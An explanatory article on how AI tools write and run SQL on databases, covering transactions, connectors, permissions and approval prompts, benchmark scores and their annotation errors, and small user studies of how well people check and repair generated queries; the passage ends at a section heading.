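# Human expertise and oversight of AI tools that act on databases

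## What do AI tools do with a database, and what is left to the operator?

An AI database tool uses a language model to write database commands, run them, or both. A person types a question or an instruction in ordinary language, and the tool turns it into SQL, the standard language for reading and changing relational databases. Researchers worked on this translation, known as text-to-SQL, well before current language models existed. Many tools now also run the SQL they write, sometimes on a business's live data. Several makers of database software build such tools into their products. App builders, which create whole web applications from typed requests, make them available to people who have never written SQL.

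A database's operator is the person answerable for what runs on it, who may be an administrator, an analyst, a developer or the owner of the business. How much the operator still has to do and understand depends on how the AI tool reaches the data and who decides whether a command should run.

### Tables, statements and transactions

A relational database keeps its data in tables, with a row for each thing and a column for each property. The description of the tables, their columns and the links between them is the schema. Take a small online shop with three tables:

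| Table | Columns | One row stands for |
|---|---|---|
| customers | id, name, region, is_test | a customer account |
| orders | id, customer_id, amount, created_at | an order |
| shipments | id, order_id | a parcel sent for an order |

The shop has 1,000 orders, each linked to a customer by a customer_id that holds the id of a row in customers. Twelve of the orders link to test customers, which are accounts the developer made to try out the checkout. Shipments link to orders in the same way, and these columns allow an order to have two shipments or none.

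One command in SQL is a statement. Statements that begin with SELECT read data: `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders;` returns 1,000. INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change data. This statement sets the amount of the 12 test orders to zero:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET amount = 0
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT id FROM customers WHERE is_test = true);
```

Without its second line, the statement is still valid SQL, but it zeroes all 1,000 orders. CREATE, ALTER and DROP change the database's structure. `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN created_at;` deletes the column and every order date in it, and any part of the shop's website that reads the date stops working.

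Toolmakers rely on this division between reading and writing. The *Security Guide* for DuckDB MCP, a connector to the DuckDB database, says that the tool that creates tables and inserts, updates and deletes rows is off by default. The division is not exact, though, because a SELECT can call a function stored in the database that writes to it. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, warns that such a SELECT bypasses one of its confirmation prompts.

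Databases have a built-in way to undo a change, within limits. A transaction bundles several steps into one all-or-nothing operation. *Transactions*, from the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, illustrates this with a bank transfer in which either the debit and the credit both happen or neither does, and nobody else sees a half-finished state. BEGIN opens the transaction, COMMIT makes its changes permanent, and ROLLBACK cancels them. The shop's operator could type BEGIN, run the UPDATE above and check how many rows it changed. If the count is 12, the operator can type COMMIT to keep the change, but if it is 1,000, they can type ROLLBACK to restore the old amounts.

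All of this depends on the BEGIN. Without it, PostgreSQL treats each statement as its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds. PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* calls this autocommit mode. A tool that sends only the UPDATE has permanently changed the shop's records by the time anybody sees a row count. Some client libraries add BEGIN and COMMIT automatically, so an operator has to find out how a given tool behaves.

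The other old precaution is to keep experiments away from the live data. Production is the system the business depends on, and staging is the copy for testing. Replit, an app builder whose AI component is called Agent, gives each published app a production database and keeps a separate development database, its version of staging, for the editor and Agent's sessions. Agent cannot modify the production database. But Replit also explains that publishing the app carries over any change Agent has made to the structure of the development database, including deleted columns. If Agent drops created_at from the shop's development database on Monday and the owner publishes on Friday, the production table loses the column on Friday. Lovable, another app builder, has a more conservative default. It does not drop or rename a column that a published app may need, but adds a new column and leaves the old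 one in place.

### The path of one request

Suppose the shop's owner types "How many orders have real customers placed?" The language model has no information about this database, so the tool first adds a description of it to the question. This description varies by product. Select AI, a feature of Oracle's databases, adds only schema metadata. According to Oracle's *About Select AI*, this includes definitions, comments on tables and columns, and other content of the data dictionary, but no row values at this stage. Genie Agents, which business teams use to ask questions about company data, use a fuller description. According to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, it can include declared links between tables, sample values from selected columns, example queries, written instructions and the earlier conversation.

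For the shop, the answer hangs on whether the model connects the word "real" with a column called is_test. The name helps. Had the developer called the column flag_2 and left no comment, the model would have had to guess. Names like that are common enough: Theologitis and Suciu (2026), in *Thucy*, describe a system that checks public claims against databases, and they point to columns called "Beat" and "NIBRS Group AB" in Seattle's crime data, which they consider relatively well organised. With the shop's schema the model can write:

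```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
JOIN customers ON customers.id = orders.customer_id
WHERE customers.is_test = false;
```

The result is 988. If the owner had asked only how many orders there are, the model might equally have counted all 1,000. Both statements run without an error message. If the owner needed the other number, this is a silent error, meaning a statement that runs normally but returns or changes the wrong data.

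A language model produces text, so another program has to send the statement to the database. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced the standard in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. In Model Context Protocol (2026), the host is the application the operator uses, and a client inside it sends requests to a server. The server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of expected inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how the client asks for the list of tools, the model picks one, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result, which the client passes to the model. One of its example tools is execute_sql, whose main input is the text of a query. Supabase's server has a tool of the same name, along with one that lists all tables and one that makes lasting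 changes to the schema.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has no sessions, so a server cannot assume that one call belongs with the next. To hold a transaction open across calls, the protocol's guidance is for the server to issue an identifier, which the model then has to send back with each call. If a connector's developer has not built something like this, the transaction has to fit into a single call. An operator could easily overlook that this leaves no pause between UPDATE and COMMIT for a person to read the row count.

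The connector also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a program act under an identity. The credential determines what the tool can reach. According to Microsoft, the GitHub Copilot assistant in SQL Server Management Studio, the program administrators use to run Microsoft's database, works under the user's login unless somebody has designated another account. An administrator with permission to drop every table therefore gives the assistant a login with the same permission. A developer who connects an AI tool to Supabase logs in through a browser, and the tool can reach all of the developer's projects unless the developer selects a single one. In Databricks, a query runs on computing capacity under a credential that the Genie Agent's author has embedded, but the permissions on the data are those of the person asking. Somebody without access to the orders table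 gets an empty response, which could be mistaken for a sign that there are no orders.

Finally, the database executes the statement and returns the rows by the same route. Select AI can also have the model phrase the result as a sentence. Oracle's rule against sending row values to the model then no longer holds, because the model needs the data to describe it. The database also returns any errors, and the model tries again.

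Answering one question often takes several SQL statements. Theologitis and Suciu give the example of finding the Seattle neighbourhood with the most parking tickets in the second quarter of 2025. Their system runs exploratory queries to work out whether "quarter" refers to the calendar or the fiscal year and how the table records dates. The component that writes SQL then reports the statements that support its answer, and Theologitis and Suciu instruct it to leave out the exploratory and failed ones. This makes the report readable for an analyst, but it also means that the report omits some of the statements that ran. The omission matters little when a tool only reads data, but it matters a good deal when the tool can also write.

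### Who decides that a statement runs

In the most cautious arrangement, the tool suggests a statement and a person runs it. Copilot's Ask mode works this way for anything that changes data or structure. It proposes code, and the operator applies it to the editor, reviews the marked differences and decides whether to execute it. Ask mode may run read-only queries itself to answer a question. It first checks whether the query is read-only. Microsoft says this check blocks write operations but is "not a security boundary". Select AI's showsql action displays the statement without running it.

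Other tools run statements themselves but wait for approval. Copilot's Agent mode, a preview feature, works towards a goal over many steps and pauses before each query or command. The operator can allow the action once, for the session, or always. Approval applies to the tool, not the statement, so after "Allow always" the next statement through the same tool runs without a prompt. Agent mode is read-only by default, and changing that requires editing a configuration file. In Simon Willison's account of a 2026 release of Datasette Agent, an open-source assistant, the operator sees the INSERT statement, the values, the table and the permission it requires, above Yes and No buttons. The same release has a command-line option that answers yes to every prompt.

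Other tools run statements themselves. Genie Agents do so for business users, and Databricks limits the queries they generate to reads. Select AI also runs the generated query by default. In Oracle's *Examples of Using Select AI*, a user who asks how many customers exist gets the number 55,500 and no SQL, unless the request includes showsql. Elsewhere Oracle recommends inspecting the statement first and "only then" executing it, so a user who follows that advice has to depart from the default. The stakes are higher with writes. Replit's Agent writes and runs changes to development data on request. Lovable sets the permissions for its built-in backend to "Always allow" by default, so the tool acts without asking unless the owner chooses "Ask each time".

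One product can operate under several of these arrangements. Copilot covers all of them, depending on the mode, the configuration file and a choice in a dropdown list. The underlying Model Context Protocol does not settle which one applies, because it only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call (the specification uses "SHOULD" rather than "MUST"). To find out which arrangement is in force, an operator has to check the settings of the particular installation.

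### Operators and their means of control

Users of these tools differ widely in how well they know databases. Copilot in Management Studio is meant for administrators and developers who read SQL as part of their job. Oracle offers Select AI to such users and also to non-experts, who are supposed to get insights "without having to understand data structures". Genie Agents rely on the knowledge of a domain expert, who sets up the data, sample queries and instructions, while sales managers ask the questions. The least expert users are founders who have built a working business application but cannot read SQL. Replit tells its users that they don't need to write any. Lovable generates tables from prompts, along with row-level security policies, the rules inside the database that decide which rows a given user can see or change. A founder who cannot read such a policy has to test it or trust that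 it is correct.

In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, an undated post on Replit's user forum, a user new to "this level of 'coding'" asks how to make sure that the next update to a data-driven app built with Agent does not overwrite the production data. Any operator would be right to ask this, but the user asked after the app was already live. This is a single post, and Replit's setup has changed since.

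All these people can keep control at three points, if they know about them. The first comes before the tool runs anything, when someone can limit what the tool's identity can do. The database enforces that limit whatever the model writes, which is why Microsoft tells administrators to rely on SQL Server's permissions, not Copilot's approval prompts, as the security boundary. Setting the permissions takes knowledge of the database, but someone other than the tool's user can do it.

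The operator can review each statement as the tool works, but a confirmation prompt helps only someone who can tell whether an UPDATE has the right WHERE clause. The prompt may also never appear. Supabase asks for extra confirmation when it detects destructive SQL, but it warns that the detection can miss cases and that some client programs answer the prompt automatically.

The operator also handles recovery after a statement runs. ROLLBACK works only until the transaction commits, and pressing Cancel in Copilot's Agent mode stops pending queries but doesn't undo those that have already run. Once a change is committed, the operator depends on a backup from before the change, which the owner must have set up before the statement ran. Replit describes backups as optional for a development database and critical for a production one.

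## How often is generated SQL wrong, and do people notice?

A backup helps only after somebody notices an error, and silent errors are easy to miss. The damage they do depends on how often a tool makes them and how often its user catches them. Researchers have measured the tools' error rates many times on public test sets. Only a few small studies have tested what people catch, and those results are harder to interpret.

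### Scores on public test sets

In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a human annotator writes a reference SQL statement for each question. Researchers run the generated statement and the reference on the same data and compare the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions where the results match. The SQL itself doesn't have to match, so for "How many orders have real customers placed?" any statement that returns 988 passes. A wrong statement can also pass by luck. If none of the shop's test customers had placed an order yet, a statement that ignored the is_test column would still return the right number.

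BIRD is among the most heavily used of these benchmarks. According to the project's site, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, it has more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases, whose values are often as untidy as in the original data. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on it, while ChatGPT scored 39.30% in March 2023. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) reports 81.67% for a system that generates many candidate statements, refines them and chooses one in a tournament, which put it first on the leaderboard in September 2025. BIRD also has a track for single models that restricts these extra steps, on which Google Cloud reported a score of 76.13 in October 2025.

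Most of the entries on BIRD's leaderboard, including the human one, used the notes of background knowledge that BIRD supplies with its questions, for instance that a certain kind of loan requires the account type "OWNER". Without these notes, ChatGPT's score drops from 39.30% to 26.77%. An operator's tool has such notes only if somebody has written them into column comments or instructions.

Scores are lower on databases that look more like those of a large company. *Spider 2.0* (2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, and the system built for the paper solved 21.3% of its tasks when the leading score on BIRD was 73.0%. Later figures are harder to trust. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a vendor's table for one version of the benchmark, lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 50.6% and the vendor's own product at 52.9%. XLANG Lab, which maintains Spider 2.0, has also removed one set of tasks, added another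 and revised examples, so scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable.

These benchmarks mostly test queries that read data. LiveSQLBench also includes statements that manage data, which it checks with test cases instead of comparing results, and it reports the share of tasks that pass. The *LiveSQLBench* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, lists only one model, MiniMax M3, with a score of 40.2% on a 600-question version. A single score from an aggregator is weak evidence of how often a tool writes a wrong UPDATE, the mistake that damages records. Most of these scores also predate newer models, which will probably do better.

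### Errors in the reference answers

Execution accuracy is a reliable measure only if the reference statements are correct. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked two sets of reference statements. A reviewing program built on OpenAI's o3 model ran test queries against each database and flagged suspicious examples. Two of the researchers then judged each flagged example independently, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. They found faults in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of questions selected by the BIRD team. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they could check only the 121 examples with public reference statements, and found faults in 76 (62.8%). They checked a version of Spider from before October 2025, when its maintainers updated the reference statements.

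Jin and Zhu also counted questions with more than one reasonable reading and incorrect background notes as faults, so a faulty example doesn't always contain wrong SQL. One note equated "K-12" with grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten. But the most common fault, in about 58% of the faulty examples in both benchmarks, was an annotator misunderstanding the data or the schema. For example, BIRD's database of Californian schools has a column called rtype that separates schools from school districts. The annotators had labelled it as not useful, so some of their SQL statements about schools also counted districts.

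Other faults are mismatches between the question and the SQL. Several Spider statements select a date range but treat the last day as the instant at which it begins. The same slip in the shop would look like this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE created_at BETWEEN '2026-09-01' AND '2026-09-30';
```

If created_at holds a time as well as a date, the second value means midnight at the start of 30 September. The total then leaves out nearly all of that day's orders, and the result contains no sign that they are missing.

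Besides revealing problems with benchmarks, these faults show that people can miss errors even when their whole task is to get the SQL right. BIRD's annotators worked double-blind and experts reviewed the results afterwards, but about half of the audited examples still contained faults.

To see how the faults affect the scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them, 41 with changes to the SQL. For six questions they had to change the data too, because a wrong SQL statement happened to return the right answer. One question asked for the slowest lap in a motor race, and its SQL sorted the lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". No lap in the data exposed the mistake, so they added one of eleven minutes.

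They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. A system called CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh. On average, the corrections changed the verdicts on 16.4 answers per system from wrong to right and on 8.0 from right to wrong, so about a quarter of the original verdicts were reversed.

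Some systems had scored points by making the same mistakes as the annotators. In several questions, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, the keyword that makes a count ignore duplicates. CHESS lost points for including it, while SFT CodeS-15B gained points on two of those questions by leaving it out. This also makes the human score of 92.96% hard to interpret. The score measures how often people who had the annotators' notes agreed with the annotators. If the hidden test set has a roughly similar share of faults, the score can't mean that 93% of the answers were right.

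The new ranking is also uncertain. It rests on only a hundred questions, so a difference of three or four points between two systems could easily be chance. Jin and Zhu revised each example until they and their reviewing program agreed, which might favour systems that interpret questions the way a language model does. Still, correcting the answer key can move a system's score by 19 points, so such scores are a poor guide to how often a tool will be wrong on an operator's own database.

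### Writing SQL by hand against checking it

Benchmarks score generated SQL without human review. In practice, a tool may propose SQL for an operator to read and run, in the hope that the operator will catch mistakes. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, tested this arrangement with 20 people who knew SQL. They hired data analysts, business-intelligence professionals and graduate students through a freelancing site and randomly assigned them to two groups of ten.

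One group used a commercial text-to-SQL product built on GPT-4o. Ipeirotis and Zheng call it SQL-LLM because its vendor wanted to stay anonymous. The user typed a question, chose among tables the tool suggested, and saw the generated SQL in an editable window. The SQL ran only when the user pressed a button. The other group wrote SQL by hand in the editor of the data platform Snowflake. Both groups used the same data and worked on the same 12 questions from BIRD, of which four were easy, four medium and four hard.

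People who used the tool spent an average of 418 seconds on a question, against 629 for those who wrote SQL by hand. The saving was 31% (p = 0.03) in a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of the tasks and for a few extremely slow attempts. But the tool's users got only 46% of the questions right, against 64% in the manual group. The p-value for this gap is 0.08, which means that if the tool made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 8 of 100 such studies. The data are compatible with anything from a 39-point loss in accuracy to a 2-point gain. The gain in speed roughly offset the lower accuracy, so people produced 4.6 correct answers an hour with the tool and 4.2 without it.

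The wrong answers differed in how easy they were to spot. Each group submitted 120 answers:

| Outcome | With the tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, with a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
| Error message | 11 | 12 |
| Empty result | 5 | 2 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, type unclear | 4 | 2 |

The second row shows the silent errors, which make up 34 of the 65 wrong answers with the tool. People writing SQL by hand also make silent errors, and these are a larger share of their wrong answers, 26 of 43. The counts allow a rough estimate of how far an operator can trust a result that looks normal. With the tool, 89 answers were either correct or wrong but plausible, and 34 of these (38%) were wrong. By hand, it was 26 of 103 (25%). With ten people in each group, the difference may be due to chance, but both rates are high enough to be a concern.

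One of the easy tasks shows how little it takes. The question was how many authors are named Adam, and the table has a single column for the author's name. In SQL, LIKE compares text with a pattern, and a percent sign in the pattern stands for any characters or none:

```sql
author_name LIKE 'Adam%'     -- begins with Adam: 21 authors
author_name LIKE '%Adam%'    -- contains Adam anywhere: 39 authors
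```

Four of the ten tool users submitted the looser pattern, which also matches Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams. The query ran without an error and returned 39 instead of the reference answer, 21. A list of names would have made the mistake obvious, but the task was to give a count, and 39 is as plausible as 21.

The same task had a flawed hint. Every question came with a hint about columns and operators, and this one gave the pattern 'Adam' with no percent sign. That pattern excludes an author called Adam-Troy Castro, but the reference answer includes him. Six people, five of them in the manual group, followed the hint literally and lost the point. Counting them as correct widens the gap between the groups to 46.7% against 68.3% and lowers the p-value to 0.050, so whether the gap passes the usual threshold for statistical significance depends partly on how these six answers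 are graded. Ipeirotis and Zheng found another mismatch, in which the grading used the answer to a different BIRD question. They corrected it before they finished grading, which changed ten of the 240 grades.

The participants talked while they worked, and 11 of the recordings were clear enough to analyse. The tool users checked the schema on nearly every task, and two of the four with usable recordings did so mainly after they had the generated SQL. Positive remarks, such as that the query looked correct, were a poor guide to whether the final answer was right. When a tool user made one during a task, the answer was still wrong in 10 of 23 cases. In the manual group it was wrong in 26 of 75 cases, about the same rate as without such a remark. Confusion was a better guide. Tool users solved 31% of the tasks on which they voiced confusion and 67% of the others. For the manual group, the figures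 were 57% and 88%.

Ipeirotis and Zheng interpret these results as a shift of work from writing SQL to checking it. They concede that the results are equally consistent with the tool's users ending up with worse SQL and gaining nothing from checking. The system did not record the model's first version of each statement, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations or show how often users missed the model's errors, fixed incorrect statements, or introduced errors into correct ones.

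The study has other limits. The system timed out on 11 of the 12 tasks for one tool user, and excluding that person narrows the gap to 50% versus 64% (p = 0.14). Later studies used newer models than GPT-4o, and a stronger model would probably write fewer wrong SQL statements. The hints removed much of the ambiguity that real questions have. Participants earned a flat $100 whether their answers were right or wrong, and under those terms it is easier to accept a finished query than to abandon a half-written one.

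An earlier version of the paper reported a difference in the opposite direction, but Ipeirotis and Zheng could not trace its accuracy figures to the raw data, so they dropped them and graded every answer again. The new result is in the same direction as that of a 1983 pencil-and-paper test they cite, in which novices got 53% of queries essentially right in SQL and 45% in English. That difference was not statistically significant either.

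### Repairing a query that is known to be wrong

Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, used much newer models and much harder SQL. They asked 16 participants to find and fix the mistake in statements that ran but did not do what the accompanying description asked for. Eight participants had less than a year's SQL experience, four had one to six years and four had more.

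Two of the four tasks turned on the difference between "some" and "every". Suppose the shop's owner asks which customers have had every order shipped, and a tool writes:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM orders
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM shipments
              WHERE shipments.order_id = orders.id);
```

This returns every customer with at least one shipped order, including a customer still waiting for nine others. One of the study's tasks had this mistake with customers and petrol stations. The other two tasks used recursion, in which a statement repeatedly builds on its own earlier results, for example to follow a customer from month to month. In one of them, the description specified sustained growth over at least three consecutive months, but the statement compared each month with the starting month instead of the previous month.

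Each participant was assigned three tasks with ChatGPT and a search engine and one with the search engine alone, with a limit of 20 minutes per task. ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.4 for the first 13 people and on GPT-5.5 for the last three. With ChatGPT, participants completed 32 of 43 tasks (74.4%). Without it, they completed 5 of 16 (31.2%) and either ran out of time or gave up on the rest.

A task counted as complete, though, once the participant submitted a repair, whether or not it was correct. Of the 32 repairs made with the model, 23 (71.9%) were correct, and participants submitted the other nine, which were wrong, as finished. Without the model, one of five was correct. Sullivan and colleagues also tested whether participants understood the query they had worked on. Participants gave 14 correct responses out of 24 (58.3%) after using the model and three out of four after working without it.

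The completion rate was more than twice as high with the model, but Sullivan and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. Unassisted tasks had taken so long in trial runs that they gave each person only one, which made the two conditions unequal. They do not compare correctness or comprehension between the conditions. The unassisted percentages for these rest on five repairs and four responses, so one person could change them by 20 points or more. The change of model near the end also complicates the comparison.

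The recordings are more informative about how people worked. Sullivan and colleagues distinguish three states of reasoning: orienting (working out what the description asks for and what the statement does), fixing (diagnosis and repair), and verifying (running or tracing a candidate repair to see whether it is right). People moved back and forth between these. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes per task orienting, but only 1.3 minutes fixing and 1.3 verifying. In 29% of the attempts they never verified a repair, though three of those attempts still ended with one being submitted. In eight attempts, the model produced a candidate before the person had begun on a repair, so the person went straight to judging the model's solution.

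Most participants kept at least part of the job for themselves. Of the 136 prompts that Sullivan and colleagues analysed, 41.2% asked only for help in understanding, such as what a piece of SQL does. Another 33.1% asked for a limited step, such as an opinion on the person's own idea about the bug. Only 25.7% asked the model to find or fix the error itself. How much participants delegated depended more on education than on SQL experience. Graduate students delegated the most, with 42.0% of their prompts asking the model to find or fix the error. Undergraduates mostly asked for explanations, and some told the model not to reveal the answer. Participants still used code from the model in 29 of the 43 tasks.

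The model did better on its own than the people using it. Sullivan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the description and the faulty statement ten times for each task, and its repair returned the right rows in 90–100% of the runs. The participants who could use a GPT model got 23 of 43 tasks right, or 53%. Much of the difference probably comes from what they put in their prompts. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the description nor the schema. The petrol-station query, for example, is valid SQL, so a model can't detect the error without the customer's question, which said "every".

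This doesn't mean that the participants should have left the repairs to the models. When Sullivan and colleagues added the schema to the prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 70% on one task and 60% on another. GPT-5.5, the newer model, repaired three of the tasks every time and failed the fourth in all ten runs. That task awards bonus points over consecutive months, and GPT-5.5 seems to have restarted the count after gaps in the monthly records, which the reference statement does not do. That may be a defensible reading of the description, in which case the 0% score reflects a different interpretation rather than a mistake. Someone still has to decide which reading the business intends, and an operator without a reference statement would not see that there were two.

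When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote the SQL from scratch, with the description and the schema but no faulty statement, both got the two "every" tasks right in all ten runs. On the recursive tasks they scored 10% and 0%. Even a faulty statement probably gives a model a good deal of information about how its author understood the question.

### Interfaces that help people find errors

If reading the SQL isn't enough, a tool could explain it. Ipeirotis and Zheng summarise two earlier experiments with this idea. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning and colleagues (2024) gave people model-written SQL to repair, along with one of three aids: a step-by-step breakdown, a diagram, or a dialogue in which the system asked questions. They found no significant difference in time or accuracy between these aids and plain editing of the SQL. People liked the step-by-step version best,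 and non-experts found it more useful than experts did. The dialogue often introduced new errors. Ning and colleagues attributed the lack of benefit mainly to how difficult the errors were, and noted that the aids did little to help people check their repairs.

SQLucid, which Tian and colleagues presented the same year, did better. It explains the query in ordinary language, highlights which part of the explanation matches which part of the SQL, and lets the user edit the explanation directly. In a study with 30 participants, people completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, 67% with DIY, which shows intermediate results on a small sample of the data, and 56% with MISP, which asks the user to confirm columns and conditions. SQLucid also narrowed the gap between novices and experts.

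The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ning and colleagues compared their aids with plain editing, while SQLucid was compared with other aids. One of those relies on the kind of dialogue that worked badly for Ning's participants. SQLucid may be a real improvement on reading the SQL, or it may only be better than two weaker tools. It also made people more confident (6.4 on a seven-point scale, against 5.3 and 3.8 for the other two tools). Greater confidence is welcome if people are right more often, but Ipeirotis and Zheng's recordings are a reason to track confidence and correctness separately.

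### How far the studies agree

In the two main studies, people using a model reached an answer sooner, or reached one they otherwise wouldn't have, but many of the answers they submitted were wrong. The results differ on whether the model improved accuracy. Ipeirotis and Zheng found lower accuracy with the tool, while Sullivan and colleagues found that far more tasks ended in a correct repair with the model, though neither comparison is firm. Differences in the models and tasks may explain some of this. The analysts who wrote SQL by hand could answer most of their questions without help, so the tool could add little besides speed. The people who faced recursive queries with only a search engine mostly failed, so almost any assistance would have been an improvement.

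Neither study directly measured whether people notice a silent error. Sullivan's participants knew from the start that the statement was wrong, which an operator wouldn't know. Their nine wrong repairs are still informative, because they were looking for mistakes and had just found or been shown one. Ipeirotis and Zheng's users weren't told of any errors, but without the model's first drafts there is no way to count the errors they caught. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose a next experiment that would plant wrong statements and record how many of them people spot.

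Both studies also leave out people who cannot read SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng screened for SQL skills, and although half of Sullivan's participants were beginners, they were recruited through a mailing list for database practitioners and the researchers' professional networks. A founder who built the shop with an app builder and has never seen a LIKE pattern can't check one. Older evidence suggests that tools can help such users get data. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite a system called NaLIR, with which people who knew little SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks, compared with 56 using a filter-based search interface. But NaLIR was a research system from 2014, and comparing it with another way of searching doesn't show how often those people would have noticed a plausible wrong answer.

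## What must an operator know to write, check and bound a statement?

To notice a plausible wrong answer, an operator has to know what the data mean, how a database computes a result from a statement, and how to test that result. If the statement changes data, the operator also has to know how to limit the change. Database courses teach much of this, but research shows that students still make some mistakes after being taught, and several of these mistakes also appear in SQL that language models write.

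### Mistakes that survive training

Taipalus and Perälä (2019), in *What to Expect and What to Focus on in SQL Query Teaching*, studied 744 university students who had about a week for each of three sets of exercises. The students could try as often as they liked, use any material, and see the correct result table the whole time. Even so, 2,765 of their 8,773 final answers (32%) were wrong.

Taipalus and Perälä sorted the mistakes by what it takes to detect them. A syntax error produces an error message. A statement with a semantic error makes no sense for any question, so a careful reader can find the error from the statement alone. For example, no row can satisfy the condition that a customer's region is both "North" and "South". A statement with a logical error would correctly answer a different question, so only someone who knows the intended question can find the error.

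Logical errors, typically a wrong condition or a wrong column in the output, were the most common kind of error in the final answers to all 15 exercises. In nine exercises, wrong operators were more frequent among the final answers than among all attempts, which suggests that students seldom found and fixed them. The two hardest exercises needed a subquery (a SELECT inside another statement), and only 41% and 43% of the answers were right. In the first exercise that needed output from several tables, a third of the wrong answers lacked a join and a fifth returned duplicate rows.

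Brass and Goldberg (2005), in *Semantic Errors in SQL Queries*, found a different mix in four exams at the University of Halle. Only 27% of the answers were correct. Another 29% contained an error that a reader could spot without knowing the task, and 10% contained an error that a reader could spot only by knowing it. Students in an exam don't have a week to run their statements and fix whatever looks odd, which may explain why so many of the easily spotted errors remained. Brass and Goldberg also counted an answer in the 10% only if it had no other kind of error.

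Some researchers argue that databases should warn about statements that make no sense, as compilers do for other languages. According to Taipalus (2023), several popular database systems already detect such errors while planning how to run a statement, but often don't report them to the user. Software could therefore take over part of the checking. A program that has only the statement can't detect logical errors, because it has nothing to compare the statement with.

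Some mistakes come from false beliefs about SQL that people hold confidently. In *Identifying SQL Misconceptions of Novices* (Miedema, Aivaloglou and Fletcher, 2021), 21 students thought aloud as they wrote SQL. The researchers traced their errors to earlier courses, overgeneralising, the everyday meaning of English words and a faulty picture of what the database does. A follow-up questionnaire, described in *There is no ambiguity on what to return* (Miedema, Liut and colleagues, 2024), went to 249 students at six universities. In 24% of the answers to one pair of questions, students added DISTINCT to a column of ids that could not contain duplicates, although one of the questions asked for the shortest correct statement. They rated their certainty on these questions at almost 6 out of 7.

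All of these people were learning to write SQL, and none of the studies tested whether operators overlook the same mistakes in statements written by a tool. But generated SQL does contain these mistakes. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark for detecting errors, includes missing and needless DISTINCTs, wrong sort orders and missing output columns. *TAHOE* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds LIMIT 1, which cuts the result to a single row, when the user wanted ties included. If the shop's owner asks which customer has placed the most orders and two customers tie, the statement returns one name without showing that there was a tie. *TAHOE* concludes that detecting such an error requires a known correct answer or a person.

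### What the data mean, and how to put it in a request

Much of what a statement depends on isn't in the SQL, and the statement still runs if a model guesses it wrong. The operator therefore has to know what one row of each table stands for, which columns can be empty, and what the numbers measure. The amount column in the shop's orders table could hold euros or cents, with or without tax. The created_at column could hold local time or UTC, the international reference time.

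People often leave information about the database out of their prompts. In the debugging experiment by Sullivan and colleagues, only eight of the 60 prompts about SQL gave the model any information about the schema, and only five gave it all the schema information the participant had. One participant realised during the session that the model "has no idea what the schema looks like". Unlike a general chatbot, a tool that connects to the database can usually read the schema directly, but it can't find a definition that nobody has written down.

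Suppose the shop's owner types "How much did we sell in September?" This leaves open whether a sale happens when the customer orders or when the parcel leaves, whether test customers count, and where September begins. A request that settles these points could read:

> What was the total of orders.amount for September 2026, in euros including VAT? Include orders created from 00:00 on 1 September up to, but not including, 00:00 on 1 October, Helsinki time. Count each order once, whether or not it has shipped. Leave out customers where is_test is true. Use the production database, read only, and show the SQL and the number of orders in the total.

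The end date matters because of the BETWEEN mistake in the Spider benchmark, which lost most of the last day. The time zone matters because Helsinki is three hours ahead of UTC in September. If the database stores UTC, it records an order from 1 a.m. on 1 September under 31 August. A tool for PostgreSQL might handle this as follows:

```sql
WHERE created_at >= '2026-09-01 00:00 Europe/Helsinki'
  AND created_at <  '2026-10-01 00:00 Europe/Helsinki'
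```

This works if the column's type includes a time zone. If the type is "timestamp without time zone", PostgreSQL ignores the words Europe/Helsinki and gives no warning. With UTC times in the column, the total then leaves out the first three hours of September and includes the first three of October. The statement names the right city either way, so checking it also means looking up the column's type.

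The request is for the number of orders because a count is easier to check than a sum of money. It also specifies the environment, since one tool may be connected to both production and staging, and the two databases may have the same name. To check which one the tool is using, the operator can have it show the newest order, which should be a few minutes old in a busy live shop and is usually older in a staging copy. Writes have to be blocked through permissions, because the words "read only" in the request don't prevent them.

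Definitions that apply to every request belong in the database. For example, `COMMENT ON COLUMN orders.amount IS 'Euros, including VAT';` attaches the unit to the column, and a tool such as Select AI can pass it to the model with every question. But a fuller description doesn't guarantee a right answer, and in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, adding the schema sometimes made GPT-5.4 less accurate.

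### A total that counts an order twice

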